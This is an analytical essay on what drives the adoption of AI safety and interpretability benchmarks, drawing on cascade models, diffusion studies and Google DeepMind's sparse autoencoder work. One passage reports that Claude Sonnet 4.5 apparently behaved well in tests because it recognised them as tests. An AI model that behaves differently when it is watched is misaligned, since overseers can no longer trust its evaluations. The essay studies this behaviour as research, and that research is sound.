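Suppose a free, easy-to-run benchmark has a 90% chance of wide use if researchers agree that it is good, and a 70% chance if they don't, because many people will run it anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. An observer who began with a 50% belief in agreement (odds of 1 to 1) should raise it to only 56% (odds of 1.3 to 1) after learning that the benchmark is widely used.

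Now suppose a test is expensive and its makers have released no materials. Its chance of wide use is 50% if researchers agree that it is good and 5% if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so if the test is widely used, the same observer should raise the probability that researchers agree from 50% to 91%.

The same figures also show what the observer should conclude if a test fails to catch on:

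| Test | Chance of wide use with agreement | Chance without agreement | Belief in agreement after wide use | Belief in agreement after little use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and easy | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Costly, nothing released | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Low usage of a free benchmark is much more informative than high usage. If a lab gives away a convenient benchmark and hardly anyone runs it, researchers probably don't think much of it, assuming they have heard of it.

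These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The conclusion depends heavily on the second column. If the free test had only a 30% chance of wide use without agreement, the ratio would be 3 and the observer should put the probability of agreement at 75%. Two people can therefore accept the same usage count and reasonably disagree about what it means if they have different estimates of how many researchers would run a free test they didn't believe in.

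If convenience, reviewers and lab influence would each make wide use of a benchmark equally likely, its popularity does not favor any of these explanations over the others, because the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

### Counting independent judgements

Usage counts could be strong evidence of agreement if each group chose its benchmarks independently. Suppose 50 groups have adopted a test, and each adoption has a likelihood ratio of just 1.3 in favour of agreement. With independent decisions, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.3 to the power of 50, or about 500,000 to 1.

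That would be a bad mistake for most benchmarks. The groups read the same papers, download the same weights and submit to the same conferences, so their decisions tend to go together. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent judgements that would be as informative as *n* related ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two groups' judgements. If *r* is 0, all *n* judgements count in full, and if *r* is 1, they count as one. With 50 groups and a correlation of 0.3, the result is

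50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50 / 15.7 ≈ 3.2

so the 50 groups are worth about three. Three independent decisions with a ratio of 1.3 each would give odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a belief of 69%. This is a rough translation, since the formula strictly describes how well errors cancel in an average, but it is far closer to the truth than 500,000 to 1.

Adding more users provides almost no further evidence. At the same correlation of 0.3, 500 groups count as only 3.3 independent ones, and no number of groups can count as more than 1/*r*, which is 3.33. Five groups that decided independently would be better evidence than 500 correlated ones. If the correlation were 0.05, the original 50 groups would count as about 14 independent ones. An observer therefore learns more from finding the varied users that Miller's diversity condition requires than from finding more users.

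The correlation of 0.3 is also invented. Estimating the real one would require knowing what each group thought of the test, which usage counts don't show.

### Information cascades

Judgements can also become dependent because researchers watch what others do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people can copy one another even if they place no value on conformity. In an informational cascade, each person has good reason to follow the people before them, whatever their own information suggests.

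Their simplest model, applied to benchmarks, has research groups decide one at a time whether to adopt a new one. Each group forms a private opinion that is as likely to be right as any other group's, and it sees what earlier groups did but not what they thought.

The first group follows its own opinion. Suppose it adopts the test. If the second group also likes the test, it adopts it too, and if it doesn't, the two opinions cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose it also adopts the test. The third group should now adopt the test even if it has a low opinion of it, because the two earlier adoptions are stronger evidence than its own opinion. The fourth group knows this, so it learns nothing from the third group's choice and is in the same position, as is every later group. A hundred papers may then use the test even though at most two of the choices reflected a group's own opinion of it.

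A cascade can start slightly later if the first groups disagree, but Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the chance of going ten decisions without one is below 0.1%, even when private opinions are hardly better than guesses. Many cascades are also wrong. If each group's opinion is right 60% of the time, their formula gives a 63% chance that the field settles on the right choice, which is barely better than asking one group. If 101 such groups had judged the test independently and voted, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

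Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme example. A hundred people are choosing between two restaurants, and all start with a very slight preference for restaurant A. Each also gets a private tip, and 99 of the tips favour restaurant B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes there. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so the slight initial preference decides the matter and the second person also goes to A. Everyone else follows, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own tip and gone to B, everyone after them would have gone there too. Banerjee suggests that similar influences operate when academics choose a "hot" research topic.

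A lab that moves first can start a cascade immediately if its opinion is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's. The second group should then copy the lab regardless of its own opinion, and later choices reveal nothing about what the groups making them think. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third group onwards would be better off if the first group were slightly *less* reliable than the others, because the second group would then use its own judgement. This complicates the argument that outsiders are wise to defer to better-informed labs, because even though each may be right to defer, the field loses their judgements.

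The model only partly fits benchmarks, because researchers publish papers as well as making choices. If later groups could see everyone's opinions of a benchmark, a long enough run of unfavorable ones would end the copying. But papers rarely give reasons for choosing an evaluation, so later groups usually see only the choice.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on the opinions of a few early users. A public finding can end one even if it is weaker evidence than a single group's private opinion. A cascade can also end when a well-informed latecomer ignores the crowd, or when people suspect that circumstances have changed. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations, private opinions are right 75% of the time and 1,000 people decide in turn. The chance of ending up in the correct cascade rises from 81% with no public information to 98% if public information arrives about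 ten times.

They mention a possible case from farming. A new hybrid corn produced three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers planting it in a New Mexico village rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse.

Lock-in and pressure from reviewers, by contrast, grow stronger with every new user. A critical audit like Chanin's could therefore have very different effects on two benchmarks with the same number of users. Users who had only been copying one another might drop the benchmark at once, while those who needed comparable scores or feared reviewers might keep it even if the audit convinced them.

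### Imitation, similarity and shared circumstances

More detailed data on who adopted which benchmark, and when, may still not separate the explanations. The economist Charles Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, examined what he called the reflection problem, which arises when an observer tries to work out whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. However long they watched, someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell which was causing the other to move, or whether something else was moving both.

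The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 60% of the researchers in some community use a benchmark. Perhaps nobody imitates anybody, and the community's hardware, funding and research interests give each member a 60% chance of using it. Or perhaps those circumstances account for only 30 percentage points, and imitation adds half of the community's own usage rate:

30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60

Explanations with and without imitation both fit the usage counts perfectly. A community with 40% usage could have reached that level without imitation, or through a baseline of 20% plus an imitation effect equal to half the community's usage rate (20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40). Comparing communities doesn't separate these explanations if all the members of each community share the same circumstances.

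The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the field. Suppose better alternatives reduce the first community's own reasons for using the benchmark by 10 points. Usage falls from 60% to 50% without imitation, but to 40% with it, because each person who stops using the benchmark gives others less reason to continue.

Manski's analysis also requires the observer to know whose behaviour people are responding to. A doctoral student might be influenced by other students in the department, the papers a supervisor cites or the staff of a frontier lab. The observer can't tell which of these matters from patterns of use alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Manski (1991) concluded that behaviour alone was too weak a basis for strong conclusions, and that researchers would have to keep relying on experiments and on people's own statements about why they act.

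Following individuals instead of group averages does not necessarily reveal influence either. A group that tends to adopt a benchmark soon after its collaborators do may not be imitating them, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion here means the spread of behaviour along those ties.

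They illustrate the problem with the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy named Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him. But the two boys may have become friends because they both like roller-coasters, and that taste for thrills might lead each of them to jump. Or they might both jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940.

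Knowing who jumped first doesn't solve the problem. Joey's jump is a sign that he likes thrills, and Ian is his friend, so he probably likes them too. Joey's jump therefore predicts a later jump by Ian even if Joey has no influence on him. In the same way, two groups may collaborate because both are interested in sparse autoencoders. One might run SAEBench in March and the other in June, even though each would have run it without the other.

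Some researchers have tried to separate influence from shared taste by using one-way ties. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should flow mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared taste should affect both equally. Citations are mostly one-way too, so researchers studying benchmarks might want to use this method. Shalizi and Thomas tested it on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the difference between the two directions still had the sign that influence was expected to produce. An unbiased method would have given that sign in about half of the runs.

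Conversely, copying can make a trait look like the cause of people's choices. In another of their simulations, people started with random choices and then copied their neighbours, who tended to be similar to them in a fixed trait. The trait came to predict people's choices even though it had never caused any of them. An observer who finds that a benchmark is especially popular among researchers with a certain background may therefore conclude that it suits their work, when they have only been copying one another.

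Shalizi and Thomas say that imitation becomes measurable if the observer can record the traits that shape either people's choices or their ties. That would mean knowing researchers' opinions, budgets and plans from before they saw what their colleagues did. The observer would still have to rule out an outside event that affected all the researchers. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and notes that people who share ties often share surroundings.

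### Doctors and tetracycline

The closest precedent for separating promotion from peer influence comes from medicine. In the classic study *Medical Innovation* (1966), the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel examined how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities in the mid-1950s. They asked doctors which colleagues they talked to and sought advice from, and used prescription records to date each doctor's first use of the drug. They concluded that doctors' influence on one another drove its spread.

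Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, pointed out that the original study had left out the drug companies. Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States during the first year. It also placed 26 advertisements in the country's leading medical journal and sent out a large sales force. One salesman recalled that they had "swamped" doctors with the brand name. The original study had itself begun as a project for Pfizer, a competitor of Lederle, to measure the effectiveness of advertising.

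The doctors themselves also pointed to marketing, with 57% naming sales representatives as the original influence on their decision and 7% naming colleagues.

Van den Bulte and Lilien then reanalysed the data for 121 of the doctors, using the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines as a measure of marketing. They measured each doctor's exposure to colleagues in four ways. Social influence was statistically significant on all four measures when they left marketing out, but on none when they included it. On one measure, the estimated odds that a doctor would adopt the drug in a given month if all their direct contacts had adopted it, compared with a doctor whose contacts had not, fell from 1.9 times to 0.85 times when they included marketing. Lederle's marketing had a clear effect.

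This is strong evidence that the original data didn't establish social influence. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already concluded from the same data that social influence wasn't the dominant factor. But the reanalysis doesn't show that colleagues had no influence, and sociologists have continued to dispute the reanalysis. Its measure of advertising was the same for every doctor each month, so anything else that grew over the same period could have produced a similar result. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that advertising may make doctors aware of a drug while colleagues persuade them to use it, and that their model could miss the persuasion. The doctors' answers give this idea some support, since colleagues were the most common final source of information before adoption, at 28%, against 5% for sales representatives.

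A later study with better data, *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011), followed 185 doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York after the launch of a drug for a chronic viral infection. It accounted for the number of sales calls each doctor received each month and for anything that affected all the doctors at once. It still found social influence, and doctors who prescribed the drug heavily influenced others more.

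The difference between the drugs may explain the different results. Doctors already knew drugs like tetracycline and could soon see whether it worked. The newer drug treated a potentially fatal disease, and its long-term benefits were uncertain. People have more reason to rely on colleagues when they can't easily judge something themselves.

Alignment benchmarks resemble the newer drug in this respect, because researchers cannot quickly check whether an interpretability test measures what it should. But researchers have less reason than doctors to seek advice first, because a poor choice wastes some of their time rather than risking a patient's life. The drug studies make peer influence plausible in alignment but do not show how large it is.

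### When promotion and peer influence arrive together

A major interpretability release reaches researchers much as Lederle's campaign reached doctors. Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope available to everyone on the same day, and papers using it accumulated afterwards. Researchers who adopted it a year later had been exposed to both Google's tools and colleagues' papers for a year.

Groups probably tend to adopt Gemma Scope after their collaborators do, which might suggest peer influence. Accounting for the release date could make this effect disappear, as accounting for advertising did for tetracycline. But that wouldn't show that the lab caused the adoption, because the release date is the same for every group, and cheaper computing or growing general interest in SAEs might have come at the same time.

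The shape of the growth in a benchmark's use doesn't show whether researchers influenced one another. Use of a new product often rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and people often take this S-shaped curve as a sign of influence among users. Van den Bulte and Lilien note that it can also appear without any influence, if the price falls steadily and most buyers would pay a middling amount while a few would pay much more or much less. If software makes a benchmark steadily easier to run, researchers deciding independently could produce the same curve.

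To separate a lab's promotion from peer influence, an observer would need a measure of promotion that differs between groups in the same month, like the sales calls in Iyengar and colleagues' study. This might be a record of which groups had a mentor at the lab or received early access to a tool. But a lab would probably favour groups that already work on its topic, so the observer would also need to know what each group was doing before the lab approached it. Iyengar and colleagues took account of each doctor's earlier prescriptions because drug companies may similarly aim their sales calls at doctors who already prescribe a lot.

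Both influences may also affect adoption. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, found that marketing aimed at individual doctors and the choices of other doctors nearby both did. It estimated the social multiplier of marketing, the extra effect that comes from doctors influencing one another, at about 11%. In such cases, crediting one influence doesn't rule out the other. If a lab's workshop persuades one group to use a benchmark, and a second group adopts it only because the first did, the second adoption depended on both the lab and the first group.

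## What predicts the adoption of safety benchmarks

Usage data can show which features popular benchmarks share, but they can't prove why a benchmark spread. *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, published by Junjie Chu and colleagues in March 2026, looked for such features in 31 safety benchmarks for language models: 12 on jailbreaks, 13 on hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact) and 6 on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads).

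These were all the benchmarks the team could find on the three topics from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to November 1, 2024. For comparison, Chu and colleagues collected 382 other papers on the same topics from four GitHub reading lists.

The main measure of adoption was citation density, the number of citations a paper receives per day after its release, excluding self-citations. The benchmark papers averaged 0.095 citations a day, or about 35 a year, and the other papers averaged 0.114. The difference was not statistically significant.

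Two doctoral researchers also separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts. They allowed up to four hours per benchmark, and the study used the better result. Twelve benchmarks ran as supplied, nine ran after repairs, three never ran and seven had no code to try. Getting a script to work took about two hours on average.

| Feature of the benchmark | Relation to citations per day |
|---|---|
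| Highest h-index among its authors | Correlation of 0.71 |
| Code that runs, against no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Code that runs without changes, against no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.005) |
| Code that needs changes, against no accessible code | No significant difference |
| Coding standards and maintenance | No significant correlation |
| Involvement of a company | No significant difference (p = 0.834) |
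| Published at a leading conference, at another conference or not at all | No significant difference (p = 0.072) |

An author has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. The correlation would be 1 if ranking the benchmarks by author prominence and by citations gave exactly the same order. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, and Chu and colleagues counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

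### How each explanation fits the results

Under the agreement explanation, experienced researchers know which problems matter and build better tests, so others sensibly choose their work. The result on coding standards slightly supports this, because if researchers put up with untidy code, they presumably value something else about the test.

But prominent scientists also tend to get more attention than others for work of similar quality, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Chu and colleagues mention both possibilities and say they can't separate them. We can rule out a third possibility, that popular benchmarks made their authors prominent, because one paper can raise an h-index by at most one point.

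The result on working code supports the convenience explanation, and a survey in the same study adds some support. Of the 42 researchers with experience in language-model safety who gave valid responses, 32 said they typically spend less than two hours checking whether a repository is usable. Many of them might therefore give up on a benchmark that takes two hours to get running.

However, the significant difference is between benchmarks with working code and those with no accessible code, and at most seven had no accessible code. The study found no significant difference between code that ran immediately and code that needed repairs, so it doesn't show that saving people an hour of work attracts more users. Teams that release working code may also be more careful about the test itself.

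The study provides almost no evidence for the reviewer explanation. Publication status reflects the decisions of reviewers who judged the benchmark paper, not those who might ask other authors to run the benchmark. The study didn't look at reviews, so it can't show whether reviewers remember benchmarks by famous people and ask for those, as a supporter of the explanation could argue.

Benchmarks with and without company involvement had similar citation densities. This is weaker evidence against the lab-influence explanation than it seems, because the category covers any company, not only frontier labs, and a lab can promote a benchmark that none of its staff helped to write. Only four of the 42 survey respondents mentioned blog posts from major labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic when asked an open question about what else affects a benchmark's visibility, but nobody had prompted them to mention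 labs.

### How much 31 benchmarks can show

With so few cases, even the clearest result, the correlation with the h-index, is imprecise. A standard approximation gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.85. The null results are even less certain. If the true correlation between coding standards and citations were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

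Chu and colleagues also tried to separate the influences by putting eight features into one regression. The highest h-index among the authors had a strong positive coefficient, while the highest citation count had a strong negative one. The signs probably differ because the two measures overlap heavily and 31 cases are too few to separate their effects. The team didn't base any conclusions on the regression.

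Measuring adoption by citations is a bigger problem here than in most studies, because researchers may be especially likely to cite famous people's work only as background. If so, the h-index would correlate more strongly with citations than with actual use. GitHub stars don't resolve this, since their correlation with citation density was only 0.47.

Of the 30 benchmarks with known release dates, 19 appeared in 2024, less than a year before the study period ended. A famous name may help a new benchmark get noticed, even if other factors determine whether people still use it three years later.

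### Working code and valid tests

The study measured the quality of the benchmarks' code. One of its measures, the Pylint score, comes from a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. These measures don't cover how well a benchmark tests safety, so the results don't show whether researchers care about that when they choose one.

Nothing in the table reflects construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Chu and colleagues note that research on science has no widely accepted way to measure scientific quality at scale. Their study therefore can't show whether researchers choose valid tests.

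Differences in code can still affect what a shared score means. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, whose version 1.0 broke older programs, and six of the 21 had problems as a result. The two researchers who ran the code repaired it differently: one rewrote the library calls and the other worked around the change. Two groups reporting results on the same benchmark may therefore have run slightly different tests, though the study didn't establish how much this changes the scores.

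In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined the validity of safety benchmarks directly. They searched conference papers and preprints for safety benchmarks, broadly defined to include tests of bias and privacy, and coded how each one defined and measured harm. They stopped at 210 benchmarks, once further batches revealed no new patterns. The sample wasn't random, and they describe their counts as indicative.

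Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 81% covered only known risks, using test cases fixed in advance, and 79% used a simple pass or failure rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

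A pass rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to risk. In one example, Yu and colleagues took published results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 95% of hateful requests and 85% of requests involving violence or extremism. It therefore failed about three times as often on the second kind. They then estimated how often people really make such requests, using a large collection of conversations with chatbots:

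estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Hateful requests made up 0.14% of the total and violent or extremist ones 0.79%. Per 100,000 requests overall, the formula gives about 7 failures on hateful requests and 120 on violent or extremist ones, so a threefold difference on the benchmark becomes a 17-fold difference in estimated exposure. The collection may not represent all users, and the estimate ignores how serious each failure is. Still, it shows that readers can't judge harm from a benchmark score without more information, such as how common each kind of request is.

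### The tests that developers report

If validity drove adoption, we might expect model developers to report the best tests available, because they have the expertise to choose them. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) compared 144 public safety datasets with the release documents for 29 leading models as of July 2024.

Developers reported numerical safety results for 16 of the 29 models. Across all 29, they used only 14 of the public datasets, six of them just once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, was the most popular and appeared in eight releases. BBQ, which tests for social bias in answering questions, appeared in six, and three other datasets appeared in three each.

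Developers were less selective than the figure of 14 out of 144 suggests. The review includes datasets published up to December 2024, and 59 of them came out that year, some too late to be used on any of these models. Developers also had private alternatives, since 11 of the 16 releases with safety results used the company's own undisclosed data.

The five popular datasets all came from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review appeared in 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, test models by having them continue a piece of text, which suited the models of the time. Röttger and colleagues argue that such tests don't reflect how people use chatbots now, and that better ones exist. Developers may have kept using the older tests for convenience rather than validity, because old scores let them compare new models with earlier ones.

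These findings also suggest that a test's appearance in release reports is not reliable evidence of its worth. The two-report rule that *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used for capability benchmarks would select eight safety datasets from the 29 releases, including the two outdated ones.

Developers of newer models show little sign of agreeing on a common standard for safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked which tests developers had reported for seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on capability benchmarks. But in a table of nine tests of safety and related qualities, most entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Stanford HAI adds that the companies test their models internally but rarely publish comparable results.

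Release reports can't have done much to popularise most of these nine tests among researchers if they hardly mention them. Labs could still have influenced adoption by promoting the tests in other ways, such as through blog posts or free tools.

Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggest that developers give social-impact reporting a low priority unless it helps them sell a product or comply with rules. The same study found that outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Outside evaluations are therefore a better starting point than developers' reports for finding the most valid tests.

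### Whether popular tests are better validated

None of these studies compares each benchmark's validity with how much researchers use it, and the indirect evidence is mixed. BBQ was the second most reported dataset in the 29 releases, yet Yu and colleagues use it as an example of a test too far removed from real life. One of its questions mentions a slim patient and an obese one and asks which has had healthy habits. Someone asking a chatbot about their health would give far more detail, and the answer would depend on medical facts.

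*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 100 critiques of AI evaluation and warns that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in well-cited benchmarks. It also describes evidence that safety benchmark scores rise with a model's general capability. A developer could then appear to make progress on safety by training a more capable model, and researchers who had adopted the benchmark would not easily notice.

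A popular test with many known faults isn't necessarily worse than an obscure one, because critics mostly examine the tests that people use. Popularity can also improve a test if its makers correct the faults that users find. The evidence shows that wide use doesn't guarantee that a safety test is valid, but it doesn't show that researchers prefer bad tests.

A direct comparison looks feasible. Yu and colleagues have released their coding of the 210 benchmarks, and other researchers could match it with a count of the papers that ran each one. They would have to account for the age of each benchmark, since older ones have had longer to attract users and were often designed for a different kind of model. Some features would be hard to study because they vary little. Only 44 of the 210 benchmarks avoid the weakness of relying mainly on a pass or failure rate, so researchers who wanted such a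 benchmark would have had few to choose from.

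## What happened after Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 the team behind Gemma Scope announced that it had become less hopeful about SAEs, but the SAEs it had released stayed online and free. The announcement gave researchers a reason to stop using Gemma Scope if they had chosen it because they trusted Google DeepMind's judgement, but not if they had chosen it because it was free. This is close to a natural experiment, because an outside event changed one cause of adoption and left the others roughly as they were, which lets observers estimate that cause's effect.

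Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Eight months later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted informal research notes reporting that SAEs had done badly on a practical task and that their team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. Seven of the eight researchers had also co-written the Gemma Scope paper. At the start of December 2025, the team announced a wider turn to "pragmatic" interpretability, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December.

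### The March 2025 experiment

Nobody knows the correct features of a language model, so Smith and colleagues judged SAEs by whether they helped with a task that matters in its own right. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means deciding whether a user wants help with something harmful, whether or not the model provides it.

The researchers expected probes that use SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than linear probes would. A linear probe can draw on everything in the model's activations, including accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features should have less opportunity to pick up such patterns.

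The team trained the probes on harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, and ordinary requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chatbots. The held-out data came from other sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some prompts in each set only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming text. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the held-out test. All the experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

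The linear probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the held-out data. Guessing would give 0.5.

A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the held-out set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

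Smith and colleagues worried that the comparison was unfair, because they had trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on ordinary text rather than on conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data was no better.

The remaining gap is partly because SAEs lose some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstruction instead of the real activations, the probe scored 0.048 lower on the held-out data but only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts.

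The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

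The failure was on one task, and Smith and colleagues found it hard to interpret. The SAEs may have missed the right features, or harmful intent may be too vague an idea for any small set of features to capture. The team called the results disheartening but said they would not have changed course without negative results from other studies as well. They speculated that the field is "over-invested" in SAEs, but wrote that "SAEs will remain a tool in our toolkit".

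### Other evidence against SAEs

One of those studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested SAE probes under four conditions that make detection difficult: little data, very uneven classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler techniques also matched SAEs at finding flaws in datasets.

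Smith and colleagues cited two more negative results, one on making models forget knowledge and the other, from AxBench, on steering. Of the negative results they cited, only AxBench's came from an outside group. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, helped write the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and a third, Arthur Conmy, helped write the one on forgetting.

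Wu and colleagues built AxBench from Gemma Scope's feature lists, and their result then contributed to Google DeepMind's loss of confidence in sparse autoencoders. A lab and the users of its free tools can therefore influence each other.

Later studies added to the case against SAEs, including MIB, in which SAE features did no better than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of methods for controlling the language in which a Llama model answers. A method using a simple direction in the model's activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the SAEs may not account for the whole gap.

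The most basic challenge came from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which created artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four SAE designs to recover them. In the more realistic of two settings, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%.

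Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and compared them with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. If the usual scores measured what an SAE had learned, the restricted versions should have done much worse.

| Measure | Handicapped SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
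| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These figures should be read with some caution because the handicapped SAEs that did best on reconstruction and editing were not fully random. Their feature directions could move until their cosine similarity with the random starting point fell to 0.8, a turn of about 37 degrees. This limit is loose enough that a direction starting at right angles to a real concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

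When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so it does seem to reflect some learning. But on detection, SAEs with completely random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as fully trained ones. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs themselves. The criticism also bears directly on the choice of benchmark, because they took the detection and editing tests from SAEBench. They conclude that good scores on such tests don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

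### The pragmatic turn and the second release

By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had also given up its ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. The team planned to measure progress instead with "proxy tasks", practical tests on current models that stand in for problems expected with future ones. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. In hindsight it called this a significant tactical error, because nobody could say what a better score made possible.

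Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations linked to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs didn't beat this very simple method.

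In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that the team still saw SAEs as useful for suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors work better. Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg later gave similar advice. Google DeepMind mentions an exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

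Less than three weeks after the pragmatic turn, Google released a larger set of sparse autoencoders than before. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team acknowledged that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, but wrote, "we still hope these will serve as a useful tool for the community".

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after concluding that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had put too much effort into them. A lab can therefore release an expensive tool for free just because it expects some people to find it useful, which weakens the argument that such a release shows the lab's confidence in the method.

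### What each explanation predicted

If lab influence means that researchers defer to a lab's opinions, they should have lost interest in sparse autoencoders when Google DeepMind's opinion changed. They should have carried on working with them if the influence comes from the tools a lab gives away.

| Explanation | Expected use of Gemma Scope after March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Less use for detection and steering as researchers absorbed the evidence; little change in exploratory work |
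| Convenience | Little change at first, then a move to Gemma Scope 2 after December |
| Reviewers | At most a slow decline, and more comparisons with linear probes as reviewers learned to ask for them |
| Lab influence through opinions | A fairly quick fall, sharpest among people close to Google DeepMind |
| Lab influence through free tools | The same as for convenience |

The first prediction assumes that researchers found the negative results convincing. Researchers who didn't could have kept using SAEs for every purpose, which would also count as agreement because they would have been acting on their own judgement. Continued use is therefore compatible with every row except the fourth, where it rules out only an opinion effect strong enough to outweigh everything else.

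### What is known about later use

Researchers didn't abandon SAEs. Google's technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, dated September 2025, gives "a surge of recent work using SAEs" as the reason for the release. The six researchers who wrote it had also signed the March post, so they had no obvious wish to exaggerate the method's success. But they were introducing a new product for SAE users, they gave no figures, and some of the work they meant may have come before March.

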